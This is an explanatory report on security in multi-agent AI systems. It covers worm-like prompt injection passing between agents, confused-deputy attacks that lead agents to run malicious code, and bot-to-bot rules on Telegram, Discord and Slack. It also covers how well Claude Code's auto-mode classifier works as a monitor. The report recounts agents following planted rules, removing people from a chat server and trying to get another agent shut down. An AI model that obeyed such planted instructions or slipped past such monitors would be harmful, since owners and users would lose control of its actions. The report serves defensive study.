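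Taking away the triage bot's permission to reply hardly helps, because the permission that matters belongs to a bot two steps away. A cautious company might still start by restricting the triage bot, since strangers can message it. For most teams the last change is probably the best, since the bots still do nearly all the work and a person only has to check the result.

Cutting a link between two agents protects only against sources whose messages arrive through that link. If the planning bot also reads customers' emails, a false claim in an email can still mislead it after messages from the triage bot are blocked. Taking a permission away from the deployment bot protects against every source, as long as no other agent within reach has it.

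Cutting the connection between two agents also fails if text can still pass between them another way. If the deployment bot checks the task list every hour for changes to install, the planning bot can still direct it through that list. In the Cline incident, the triage job and the nightly release job were similarly connected by a shared cache, though they exchanged no messages.

Replies also link agents. When the planning bot answers the triage bot, it may mention an unannounced product, which the triage bot may then mention in a public reply. Setting OpenClaw's cap on reply rounds to zero doesn't prevent this, because the sender can still wait for the first answer.

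A company can also keep a link but limit what it carries. For example, software could let the triage bot send only a report's number and a severity from one to five. The stranger could still inflate the severity, but his story about the previous version wouldn't reach the planning bot unless that bot opened the report.

Putting many agents on one allowlist creates many links between them. The owner of the household set-up lists seven agents that may exchange messages. If each can message the other six, there are 7 × 6 = 42 links, and text that one agent reads can influence what all seven do with their permissions. Splitting the agents into groups of three and four, with no contact between the groups, would leave 6 + 12 = 18 links. More importantly, a stranger's text could then influence only the group that read it.

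### Links nobody planned

The calculation depends on a complete list of links, and software can add links that its owner doesn't know about. OpenClaw fixed several of these in early 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-27004* records that before version 2026.2.15, agents' session tools could reach more sessions than some operators intended. This mattered mainly where several people who didn't fully trust each other shared an agent. OSV's *GHSA-6hf3-mhgc-cm65* (2026) rates the flaw as medium, at 6.9, based only on the risk to private information.

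In March, GitLab's *GHSA-4w7m-58cg-cmff* (2026) described a flaw affecting sandboxed helper agents. A helper should have been confined to its own session and any sessions below it, but it could also steer other helpers that the same parent had started. An owner who put an untrusted task in a sandbox might reasonably not have considered the risk to those other helpers.

Outside programs could also reach agents through the Gateway, which has a web address where a program with the right credentials can use a limited set of tools. GitLab's *GHSA-943q-mwmv-hhvh* (2026) explains that the default limits didn't block `sessions_send` or the tool for starting helpers. A caller that was supposed to run a simple tool could instead create an agent session or send instructions to an existing one.

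An upgrade can also change the links between agents by design. In September 2026, OpenClaw's *Release notes* warned owners with several agents on one Gateway to review their settings before installing version 2026.9.2. If an owner had left the access settings blank, the new version let agents with session tools read and search other agents' conversations, including those with other users. Text that a stranger had sent to one agent could therefore reach a second agent, even if the first had never sent the second a message. OpenClaw told owners to restrict access between particular pairs of agents where necessary, and to give users who don't trust each other separate Gateways.

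## Experiments on instructions that pass from agent to agent

A false bug report can reach a deployment bot only if every bot along the way passes it on. Since 2024, researchers have tested how often agents pass on such messages, mostly in small systems they built themselves. Their results bear on whether a model follows instructions more readily from another agent than from a document or a stranger, and on whether an instruction becomes less effective as agents pass it on.

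### Text that copies itself

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) tested email assistants that store incoming mail and search it when they draft a message. They wrote an email whose text makes an assistant include private details and a copy of that text in its next message. The recipient's assistant stores that message, may find it later while drafting something else, and can then infect another assistant.

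*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives figures from the second version of that paper and warns against attributing them to the first. The test used 2,000 emails from 20 Enron employees. In one configuration, about one in five messages from an infected assistant compromised a new assistant. The researchers also followed the text through 20 hops between assistants. The copying and the theft kept working nearly every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but success fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

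*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) cites the same research for a more alarming figure, that each infected assistant could infect 20 more within one to three days. If one message in five succeeds, infecting 20 assistants would take about 100 messages, so the speed depends heavily on how much email an assistant sends. The experiments took place in a controlled environment, not in real people's mailboxes.

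*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) studied agents that do different jobs within one application. One agent reads an email, PDF or web page, and the agents after it plan, summarise, edit and write. Text planted in that source makes each agent drop its own task, do something harmful and repeat the text to the next agent. Lee and Tiwari used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 360 pairings of a user's request and an attack. For scams, false content and malware links, an attack succeeded if the last agent gave the user the harmful output and kept the planted text hidden.

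Another test used text that asked the first agent to relay an instruction once, without copying itself. When each agent saw only part of the conversation, that text rarely got past two agents. The self-copying text kept spreading, though its success rate was about 20% lower than when every agent could read the whole conversation. Copying sometimes made the attack less successful. Stealing data took at least three agents working together, and in longer chains with a shared conversation, the text that didn't copy itself did about 8% better, probably because copying gave each agent another step to get wrong.

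GPT-3.5 was harder to infect than GPT-4o, mostly because it was less able to carry out the planted instructions. In failed attacks, GPT-4o ignored the planted text 66% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 9% of the time. GPT-3.5 more often did nothing or produced an error. Lee and Tiwari describe these percentages as shares of all attacks, but their chart sorts failed attacks by cause. A more capable model may therefore notice more attacks but also more reliably carry out the ones it misses.

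Finally, they simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. They infected the first agent by overwriting its instructions, so the simulation measures how the text spreads between agents, not how hard it is to infect the first one. The text reached everyone in a town of 10 by turn 4.7 on average, and everyone in a town of 50 by about turn 10.7. It spread this far only when it also made the agents' memory system rate it as highly important. Otherwise the agents stopped recalling it, and the infection died out after three turns.

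### A request from a colleague

Planted text can pass from one agent to another without copying itself. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for running teams of agents. In most of their set-ups, a coordinating agent decides which agent acts next. The user asks to see a file or web page that contains a fake error message with a suggested fix. The agent that opens it reports the error, and the coordinator tries to fix it by having another agent run the attacker's code.

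Triedman and colleagues call this a confused deputy problem. The reading agent turns a stranger's text into a team member's status report, and the coordinator acts on it as such.

The researchers ran each combination of framework, model, input and wording ten times and counted a success whenever the team would have run the harmful code. In the main test, they report average success rates of 45% to 64%, depending on the framework and type of coordination. Simple averages of the rates they give for each model are higher, at 49% to 77%, and the reason for the gap is unclear. Results for single models ranged from 2% to 100%, a spread that the averages don't show.

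Older prompt injection texts worked at most 1% of the time. When a user openly asked for the harmful code to run, GPT-4o refused 72% of the requests and never carried one out. Yet teams of agents running on GPT-4o ran the attacker's code in 58% to 90% of the main tests. The wording changed along with the sender, so the difference may arise because a fake error message is a better trick than the older texts.

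Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, compared senders more directly by having a command to install malware come from the user, from hidden text in a document, or from another agent that had read such a document. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with tools for running commands on a test machine. They then repeated the attacks on three of the models with a tool meant only for checking a network connection.

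| Where the command came from | Models that ran the malware at least once | Result with the network tool (3 models) |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 17 of 18 | Attack worked |
| A poisoned document | 15 of 18 | Attack worked |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 | Attack failed |

A model counts as vulnerable here if it ran the malware at least once across six prompts, each of which the researchers tried up to three times, so the 18 out of 18 result doesn't mean that models always obey other agents. The most effective wording for each route gives a better comparison, with a success rate of 78% for documents and 100% for requests from another agent.

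Of the 18 models that Lupinacci and colleagues tested, 15 obeyed the command whether it came from the user, a document or another agent. Two refused it when it came from the document but obeyed the user and the other agent. Only one, a version of Llama 4, fits the paper's conclusion that models obey agents even when they refuse the same command from a person.

The receiving agent also had a different role in this part of the experiment, which was to carry out whatever the other agent sent. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the sender with the effect of the role. A cleaner test would change only the sender's name and keep the agent, its instructions and the command the same.

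The network tool reversed the ranking. The agent used only the network address from a colleague's request, while the persuasive text in the other two attacks got the whole command through. When the researchers switched to a file-search tool that can also run commands, the request from a colleague worked again on all three models, so the tool's capabilities made more difference than who was asking.

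The way a text reaches an agent also affects whether it spreads. *Mind Viruses* (2026) tested self-spreading ideas, including on a simulated social site where agents read each other's posts. The kinds of text that had spread well along a direct chain of agents rarely infected other agents through a post. Each post had to compete with many others, and agents were more sceptical of social media posts they had retrieved.

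The most likely explanation is that a model obeys another agent more readily when the model's job is to do what that agent asks. The experiments don't show that models generally trust other agents more than they trust people. This is little reassurance for a company with a deployment bot, because the deployment bot's job is to take requests from the planning bot.

### Two weeks in a shared chat

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) let OpenClaw agents run for two weeks instead of giving them short tasks. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. They had email, persistent memory, shared Discord channels and unrestricted command-line access. Twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave. The aim was to find out what could go wrong, not how often, so the incidents don't give a failure rate.

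In the most relevant incident, a researcher persuaded an agent to store in its memory a link to rules that the researcher could edit. After the researcher added harmful rules, the agent removed people from the chat server and tried to make another agent shut down by emailing it. It also shared the link with a different agent without being told to. Shapira and colleagues report no harmful act by the agent that received the link.

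A researcher also told two agents to keep replying to each other, and they did so for at least nine days. They used about 60,000 tokens, fewer than 7,000 a day, which costs little. But one of them set up a scheduled job to check for the other's messages indefinitely.

Other attempts failed. An agent refused to post a planted announcement aimed at other agents, even after the researcher disguised it in several ways. In another case, an agent noticed that a researcher had asked both it and a second agent for access to files. The second agent had complied, but it agreed to stop after the first agent warned it over the same links that can spread harmful instructions.

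Agreement between agents is weaker evidence than it looks. Two agents received an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rejected the email and congratulated each other, but both had relied on a Discord account that the email said was compromised, so both would have been wrong if the email had been true.

The study provides little evidence about unattended turns, because people started most of the agents' actions and scheduled tasks often failed to run. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) tests unattended turns in three agent frameworks. A single message from an account with no special access led an agent to save the planted text. The framework's scheduled heartbeat later reloaded the text and caused the agent to send it on. In each framework, the text infected three agents in a row with no human action after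 the first message. It did the same in a fourth chain that crossed between frameworks. These four chains show that text can spread this way, but not how likely it is to do so.

*AgentWorm* (2026) uses full installations of an OpenClaw version released after the project began labelling messages between sessions. The agents communicate through simulated chat channels instead of OpenClaw's session tools, so their messages probably wouldn't carry that label. The label may also be missing when an owner's bots exchange messages in a group chat.

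### Long chains and wide networks

As with the three bots, the chances multiply. If each agent independently passes an instruction on with probability *q*, the instruction survives *n* agents with probability *q*^*n*, which cannot rise as the chain gets longer.

| Chance that each agent passes it on (*q*) | After 3 agents | After 10 agents | After 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22% | 0.6% | 0.004% |
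| 90% | 73% | 35% | 12% |
| 98% | 94% | 82% | 67% |

Experimental figures are often near the bottom row. If the 64% for Gemini 1.5 Pro is the share of chains still intact after 20 hops, each assistant passed the text on about 98% of the time. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) reports that instructions planted in content succeeded 61% to 72% of the time on three models. The instructions travelled four to six steps before reaching a stage that could have stopped them.

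Agents can pass on false conclusions as well as instructions. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), an attacking agent tries to mislead a worker agent, which then reports its conclusion to an aggregator. The aggregator sees neither the attack nor the worker's source. Across five aggregators from three labs, when the attack misled the worker, the error got past the aggregator in 751 of 757 cases (99%). This is not surprising, since the aggregator had nothing to check the report against, but it means that an extra agent at the end of a chain is not automatically a safeguard.

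Copying errors can still stop an instruction from passing between agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash to test text that spreads through agents' memories and the files they share. When the agents had to reproduce the text themselves, each failure to copy it reduced the spread. The text spread better when an outside service supplied a fresh copy at every step.

A network behaves differently from a line. If each infected agent contacts *k* new agents, it infects *k* × *q* of them on average, and after *n* rounds the expected number of newly infected agents is

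(*k* × *q*)^*n*

as long as there are enough uninfected agents left. The number grows if *k* × *q* is above 1. Take a text that succeeds one time in five, as in Cohen, Bitton and Nassi's email test. It has a 0.03% chance of surviving a single line of five agents. But if every infected assistant writes to ten new ones, each infects two on average, and the fifth round adds 32. A longer chain therefore dilutes an instruction, while a network with many contacts can amplify it. Halving the number of agents that each one can message slows the spread as much as halving the chance that a model obeys.

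An instruction can also become more persuasive as it passes between agents, because they may not pass on their doubts about it. In several of the Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the attacker's code as malicious and wrote a warning beside it. It then reported success to the coordinator without mentioning the danger, and the coordinator told it to run the code.

### Naming the sender or showing the source

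Lee and Tiwari tested whether agents resist attacks better when told that a message came from another agent. They put the sending agent's name in front of each message, much as OpenClaw now marks messages between sessions. On its own, the label cut the attack success rate by only 5%. This suggests that the agents weren't following the instructions only because they mistook the message for the user's. OpenClaw's marker gives the model more information than a name, so it may work better.

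Combining the label with other defences worked much better. When the agents also had instructions never to alter the user's request, attacks succeeded 3% of the time. When a special symbol also marked the agents' text, none succeeded. But the symbol alone had blocked every attack too, until the researchers rewrote the planted text to get around it and 76% succeeded. An attacker might find a way past the combination as well, and Lee and Tiwari acknowledge that automatically generated attacks can beat such defences.

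Giving the receiving agent the original source looks more promising. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, the aggregators made no errors once they could read what the worker had read, although the workers were still misled as often as before. In a separate simulation, the attack succeeded in 15 of 40 runs without a check, 3 of 40 when a checking agent required a quotation from the original record, and 1 of 40 when the checking agent was only told that the stored information might be unreliable. The difference between the two checks could be due to chance.

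This defence depends on the source being trustworthy. If a triage bot misread a genuine bug report, the deployment bot could catch the mistake by comparing the request with the report. But a false report written by a stranger would pass this check, because the request would match it. Reading the source also exposes the deployment bot to any instructions planted there.

### Old models, generous tools and no people to compare with

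Most of the measured rates come from models that companies have since replaced. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5 resist injection better, so a team of agents built on one of them would probably do much better than the GPT-4o teams did. Some researchers still test far weaker models. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) uses an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, released in 2024, and runs each group-chat test three to five times. An attack that fails all five times could still have a true success rate as high as 45%.

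The test systems are often easy targets. Lupinacci and colleagues gave most of their agents full command-line access and kept the safety instructions short, because they wanted to test the models' own judgement. Many companies would give an agent less access, although Cline's triage agent also had command-line access.

The experiments also gave the attackers advantages that a real attacker might lack. Lupinacci and colleagues put the planted instructions next to harmless content in the document, which made the agent more likely to retrieve them. In *AgentWorm*, the researchers infected the first agent themselves and measured what happened next. A real attacker would have to infect that agent first, and might not know which agents exist or what each can do. But real attackers can keep trying for months, while Triedman and colleagues stopped after ten runs of each variant.

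Lee and Tiwari, Triedman and colleagues, and Lupinacci and colleagues tested only software, so their rates have no human baseline. Employees also act on requests that colleagues forward, and some pay false invoices as a result. Researchers could give office staff the same false reports, with the same information about who sent them, and count how often the staff pass them on. A company that plans to have a bot forward its bug reports instead of a person needs both rates.

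## Rules for bots that message bots: Telegram, Discord and Slack

Until May 2026, a bot on the messaging app Telegram could not see what other bots wrote, even in a group they shared. Telegram's *Bots FAQ* explained that bots talking to each other could get stuck in "unwelcome loops". Two simple bots that answer every message they receive can go on answering each other until somebody turns one off. That fills the chat with junk, and if the bots use language models, their owners pay for every reply.

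Some bot makers took the same precaution in their own software. On Discord, OpenClaw used to drop every message from another bot unless the owner changed a setting. A ban like this also improves security, because a bot can't follow instructions in messages it never receives.

A bot-to-bot policy determines whether, when and how often one bot may start a turn in another. The simplest policy is a ban, but that hinders anyone building a team of agents, since a coordinating agent can't hand work to a specialist that never receives its messages. By late 2026, both Telegram and OpenClaw had become more permissive.

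### What Telegram changed

On 7 May 2026, Telegram announced in *Guest AI Bots, Bot-to-Bot Chats, Chat Automation, Custom AI Styles* that bots could now respond to other bots. Developers turn on the new mode for each bot separately. Only private chats require both bots to have it on, according to Telegram's *Bot-to-bot communication*. If either bot has it off there, the message fails to send.

In a group, only one of the two bots needs the mode, but the sender has to address the other bot in a command or reply directly to one of its messages. People with business accounts can connect a bot to handle their messages. That bot can write to other bots in the chats it is allowed to use, and only the sending bot needs the mode.

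A developer who never turned the mode on may therefore still receive messages from other people's bots. Anyone who relied on the ban when writing a bot in 2025 can no longer assume that every message comes from a person. Telegram marks messages that a bot sends as itself, so the developer can program their own bot to ignore them. Filtering these messages may be harder for business accounts, where the connected bot writes on behalf of the owner.

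The mode can also expose a bot to much more text than its developer expected. Telegram normally shows a bot only the group messages that concern it, but if the bot is a group administrator or has its privacy setting turned off, the mode lets it receive everything other bots write in the group. A moderation bot usually needs administrator rights to delete spam, so a developer who turns on the mode to let it talk to one other bot also lets it read messages from every other bot in the group.

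### Loops become the developer's job

Telegram used to prevent loops by banning bots from contacting each other, but it now makes developers responsible for ending them. It recommends discarding repeated messages, limiting how often a bot replies, and capping the length or duration of each exchange. Telegram warns that it may restrict bots that handle loops badly.

Discarding repeats works on a bot that keeps posting the same error message, but it can miss a loop between two language models, which often word each reply differently. A rate limit makes a loop slower and cheaper without ending it. To end the loop, a developer could set a maximum length for the exchange, such as ten replies after the last message from a person, and then stop the bot until a person writes again.

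Telegram built a stricter limit into guest bots, which it announced the same day. A user can bring up to three into a chat by mentioning them in a message. Each can post one reply and receives nothing more from the chat unless someone mentions it again or replies to it.

### OpenClaw's settings, platform by platform

OpenClaw's owners can usually choose whether the agent ignores messages from other bots, accepts them, or accepts only those that mention it. The default depends on the platform.

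| Platform | Does another bot's message start a turn by default? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Discord | Yes | The usual access and mention rules |
| Slack | Yes | The usual rules, and in channels either the bot is on the channel's list or an owner is a member |
| Google Chat | Apparently not | If the owner accepts bots, group spaces still require a mention by default |
| Matrix, an open chat network | No, for other accounts set up in the same OpenClaw | The owner can accept all their messages or only mentions |
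| Telegram | Yes, if the bot passes the checks for people | No separate setting for bots |

OpenClaw used to ignore other bots on Discord by default, but it now accepts their messages. Owners who explicitly turned bots off keep that setting, but those who relied on the old default may now have an agent that answers bots. OpenClaw's *Discord access control* includes an example of a channel where anyone can talk to the agent without mentioning it. If an owner set up such a channel before the change, the same settings would presumably now let every bot in the channel talk to the agent.

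OpenClaw added the most protection on Slack. According to OpenClaw's *Slack access control*, another bot's message in a channel can start a turn only if the owner has listed that bot for the channel or at least one named owner belongs to the channel. If OpenClaw can't check the membership, it drops the message. This keeps strangers' bots from using the agent in channels its owners have never joined. But an owner who is asleep still counts as a member, so the agent can run with nobody watching.

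On Slack, agents normally respond in a channel only when a person or another bot mentions them. But by default, OpenClaw also treats as a mention any reply to the agent's own message and any follow-up in a thread where the agent has already taken part. After the first exchange, another bot can therefore keep the conversation going without naming the agent again.

Blocking other bots prevents them from starting a turn, but the agent may still read their messages. If a colleague asks it to summarise the channel, the history it reads may include a blocked bot's messages, depending on what else the owner has restricted. The agent would then encounter any instruction planted in those messages while handling a trusted person's request.

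Slack's *Agent design* describes handoffs between agents as "still being defined and under exploration" and advises developers to start with restrictive defaults. OpenClaw accepts bots by default, which is hard to reconcile with that advice, although the condition about owners helps. Slack also says that an agent shouldn't use information that the person invoking it couldn't open. When a bot invokes the agent, it isn't clear whether the limit is the bot's own access, its owner's, or that of the person whose request it is passing on.

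On Matrix, OpenClaw's *Matrix access control* applies the ban to other accounts configured in OpenClaw. OpenClaw presumably applies the same rules to someone else's bot as to a person, because it has no record that the account is a bot. If the owner accepts bot messages only when they mention the agent, bots can still send direct messages without a mention.

OpenClaw has a setting for accepting messages from bots on Google Chat, but does not list Google Chat among the platforms that accept them by default. According to OpenClaw's *Google Chat*, strangers who send a direct message need the owner's approval first, using the same pairing codes as on other chat apps.

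Accepting only messages that mention the bot is a compromise that lets one bot ask a question and another answer without setting off a third turn. *Discord 安全配置指南*, a Chinese guide to safe Discord settings from a project with several OpenClaw bots, recommends it for this reason. The guide also describes bots that began mentioning each other unprompted, until a message to everyone set them all off and ruined the channel. It attributes the incident to a combination of three settings, so the incident doesn't test the mention rule alone, and nobody appears to have confirmed it independently. It does suggest a weakness in the rule, because a language model can write a mention as easily as any other text.

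### Twelve hundred messages an hour

If a bot gets through these rules, OpenClaw has a second safeguard against loops. By default, OpenClaw's *Bot loop protection* allows each pair of bots in a conversation 20 events in any 60 seconds, counting both directions together. If the pair exceeds that limit, OpenClaw suppresses its messages for the next 60 seconds.

A pair that sends one message every three seconds stays exactly within the budget:

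20 messages a minute × 60 minutes = 1,200 messages an hour

That is 28,800 a day, and the guard would suppress none of them. An owner can lower the budget, but even the five a minute in one of OpenClaw's examples allows 300 an hour.

The guard is better at stopping fast loops. If two bots only reply to each other and OpenClaw drops a message, the receiving bot has nothing to answer, so the exchange ends unless something else, such as a schedule, prompts one of them.

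Language models often reply too slowly to set off the guard. Suppose a monitoring bot posts an alert in Slack, an agent replies after eight seconds, the bot thanks it two seconds later, and the agent replies to the thanks, and so on. The pair sends 12 messages a minute, well within the budget. If this starts at 10pm, the agent will have run 3,600 turns by 8am. At an assumed one cent a turn, that costs the owner $36. The two agents that Shapira and colleagues kept talking for at least nine days exchanged messages much more slowly than this.

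In July, OpenClaw said the guard "prevents two bot identities from replying to each other indefinitely". By November, it said slower exchanges could continue. The default numbers had not changed, so the new description is more accurate.

Several bots together can also produce far more traffic than one pair because each pair has its own budget. A group of ten contains 45 pairs, which together can produce 900 events a minute. On Telegram, two bots that post only under a channel's name can avoid the guard because their messages don't identify a bot as the author.

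OpenClaw uses a firmer limit when several of its own agents share a group thread. One incoming message can lead to at most four rounds and 32 agent turns in total. Because this limit doesn't depend on speed, it also ends slow exchanges. A similar cap for outside bots would have stopped the thank-you loop within minutes, though it would also interrupt two bots working on a long, legitimate job.

These limits don't depend on what the messages contain, so, like OpenClaw's cap on reply rounds, they do little to stop a harmful first message. A tight budget gives an attacker fewer attempts, but it mainly helps control cost and clutter.

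### A webhook that counts as a person

Discord's old ban also blocked some harmless uses. A Discord webhook is an address that lets outside software post in a channel, and Discord marks those posts as coming from a bot. SynapseAI's *trustedWebhooks for Discord* reproduces a request from OpenClaw's issue tracker, number 42663, to exempt certain webhooks from the ban. Its examples were voice input, iPhone shortcuts and other automations. For instance, someone could dictate a task to a phone, which would post the text in Discord for the agent to carry out.

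The proposed code would check each webhook against a list of trusted ones. It could also replace the webhook's identity with a human user's ID, which would be convenient because the agent would then treat a dictated message as if its owner had typed it.

Anyone who obtains the webhook's address can post through it. If OpenClaw has replaced the sender's ID with the owner's, later checks may give a stranger's message the owner's access. The same could happen even if the address stays secret, when a trusted automation forwards text from outside. For example, if the owner uses the webhook for dictation and later connects it to a service that posts new emails, anyone who emails the owner can write messages that appear to come from the owner. OpenClaw's heartbeats had a similar flaw when webhook text arrived in a turn that kept the owner's status.

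The list of trusted webhooks is useful even without this replacement. OpenClaw could accept a webhook under the webhook's own ID and give it only the tools its job needs. For example, it might let a dictation shortcut add a reminder but not run commands or read mail. Now that OpenClaw accepts bots on Discord by default, many webhooks may not need an exception if they meet the channel's other rules.

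### Five rules and five ways to fail

The choice between these policies depends on which failure worries the owner. The table covers cases where the software applies each rule correctly and the owner uses no other rule.

| Rule | Unknown bot | Endless loop | Impersonation | Approved bot that someone has hijacked | Contact through a shared file or ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block all bots | Stops it | Stops it | Fails if a bot passes as a person | Stops it, since no bot has approval | No protection |
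| Allowlist | Stops it | No protection between listed bots | Helps if the platform verifies IDs | No protection | No protection |
| Mentions only | No protection | Stops it while replies contain no mentions | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Approval of each new contact | Holds it until the owner decides | No protection after approval | Helps if the owner can verify who is asking | No protection until the owner withdraws approval | No protection |
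| Rate limit | Limits its attempts | Stops fast loops but not slow ones | No protection | Limits its attempts | No protection |

An allowlist and approval of each new contact both deal well with unknown bots, but an allowlist requires the owner to know in advance which bots the agent will need. With approval, a new bot can request access, as people do when OpenClaw sends them a pairing code. This is more flexible, but an owner who receives many requests may start accepting them without much thought, and a request that arrives at night has to wait. Once the owner accepts a request, the bot has standing permission.

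How easily someone can impersonate a sender depends on how the software recognises senders. OpenClaw recommends stable ID numbers on Discord because they are safer than names, and on Slack it never uses a display name as proof of identity. Slack can verify the user ID on a message that comes directly from its servers. If the message comes through a relay, OpenClaw can authenticate only the relay, so it doesn't give the sender administrator authority. An allowlist that contains names, or a webhook with a person's ID, removes much of this protection.

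A hijacked bot is the hardest case for an owner who wants bots to cooperate. If an attacker plants an instruction in something an approved bot reads, the bot's next message still comes from the right account, mentions the right agent and stays within the rate limit. The three-agent chain with the false bug report failed this way. Only a complete ban on messages from bots would stop it, but that would also block useful messages.

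For most teams, the best starting point is probably an allowlist of IDs, a requirement to mention the agent, and a fixed cap on replies after a person's last message. These rules keep out strangers' bots and end loops, but they take some set-up and occasionally stop an exchange too early. They all let through the first message from an approved bot, so the owner still has to decide which tools the agent may use when another bot starts the turn.

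Agents can also influence each other through shared files and tickets without exchanging messages, as the planning and deployment bots could through their task list. No rule in the table helps with this, so the owner has to restrict who can write to those files and tickets or what an agent may do after reading them.

Agents may also communicate in ways nobody planned. Suppose a company blocks all messages between its agents but forgets that they can all write to the same temporary folder, and one agent starts leaving requests there for the others. An allowlist or rate limit on an official chat channel would not apply to those requests. A company that relies on such rules also needs to monitor where its agents can read and write, and to limit their tools and network access on the assumption that they may receive messages it never approved.

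## A classifier in place of the absent approver: Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's figures from 2026 suggest that people usually approve whatever an agent proposes. If so, leaving an agent unattended may remove less protection than it seems. This would weaken the case for tighter permissions on unattended agents, which is based on the assumption that a person at the screen would stop a bad action.

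### How people use the approve button

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most proposed commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work, which suggests that they read plans but approve individual commands without reading them closely.

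Anthropic also ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were in a general coding study. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode's approval classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

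The testers worked in a test environment, so they had little to lose by approving. A developer whose own customer database was at risk would probably look harder. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. Even so, the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, so a person clicking through prompts would have added almost nothing.

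Experienced users supervise Claude Code differently from new ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers interactive sessions by users who had signed up since 19 September 2025. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic concludes that people stop approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start.

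Many users have also given standing permission while at the keyboard, so many interactive sessions had no more approval than an overnight run. By June, 62% of users had turned off permission prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

### One action through auto mode

In August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for interactive sessions, so these sessions now usually have the same kind of check as scheduled tasks.

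Before Claude acts, Claude Code first applies the user's rules. A deny rule blocks the action, and a narrow allow rule, such as one for a particular test command, lets it through. Auto mode suspends broad allow rules, such as one that permits any Python program, because the agent could use them to run almost anything unchecked. Claude can usually read files and edit those in the working folder without review, but edits to sensitive files, such as Claude's own settings, need review. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and connector calls.

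The classifier receives the user's messages, Claude's tool calls and the project's standing instructions, which Claude Code keeps in a file called CLAUDE.md. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, because they can contain planted instructions. If a web page contains an instruction to send a file of passwords to an outside address, and Claude tries to follow it, the classifier receives the attempt but not the page. It can reject the attempt because the user never asked for the file to be sent.

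Because of this protection, when Claude tries to cancel a job by its number, the classifier can't distinguish a number Claude looked up from one it invented. The instructions file may also leave a gap, because a run that starts from a stranger's pull request may use the stranger's version of the file and pass planted text to the classifier.

The classifier decides in up to two stages. It first gives a one-word answer and blocks if in doubt. If it blocks, it looks at the same material again and reasons before deciding. It compares the action with a list of blocked categories, then with the exceptions, and then with what the user asked for. For instance, "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of branches from the shared repository.

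A separate filter scans the results of tool calls before Claude reads them and adds a warning if they seem to contain planted instructions.

Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push". The classifier enforces them, but according to Anthropic it can stop enforcing one if Claude Code condenses a long conversation and drops the message that set the limit. A deny rule is safer for a long overnight run.

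Anthropic has also dealt with a version of OpenClaw's problem with messages between sessions. When Claude gives work to a helper agent, its instruction becomes the helper's user message, so the task would look as if the user had authorised it. The classifier therefore reviews the assignment before the helper starts, and the helper's actions and report afterwards. If it finds a problem in the report, Claude still receives the report with a security warning attached.

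### Misses and false alarms

Anthropic published error rates for three sets of actions in March, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Test set | Number of actions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Claude Code at Anthropic | 10,000 | 0.4% of harmless actions blocked |
| Real cases where Claude went beyond what the user had authorised | 52 | 17% missed |
| Artificial attempts to send data to outsiders | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |

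The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The second stage made these mistaken blocks much rarer, but it raised the miss rate for the artificial attempts from 1.8% to 5.7%.

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for everyday work and the least certain. It comes from about nine missed actions in a sample of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

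To see what these rates mean in practice, suppose the classifier reviews 1,000 actions and a share *h* of them is harmful. With the 17% miss rate and the 0.4% false-alarm rate, the expected numbers are

missed harmful actions = 1,000 × *h* × 0.17

harmless actions blocked = 1,000 × (1 − *h*) × 0.004

| Assumed harmful share (*h*) | Harmful actions | Missed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that were right |
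|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 17% |
| 1% | 10 | 1.7 | 4 | 68% |
| 5% | 50 | 8.5 | 4 | 92% |

The harmful shares are assumptions, and the right share depends heavily on the task. In the middle row, a job with 50 reviewed actions a night would reach 1,000 in 20 nights, and the classifier would let through one or two of the ten harmful actions. People who caught only 13.6% of harmful actions, as the testers did, would let through eight or nine. A careful reviewer might catch all ten, and Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

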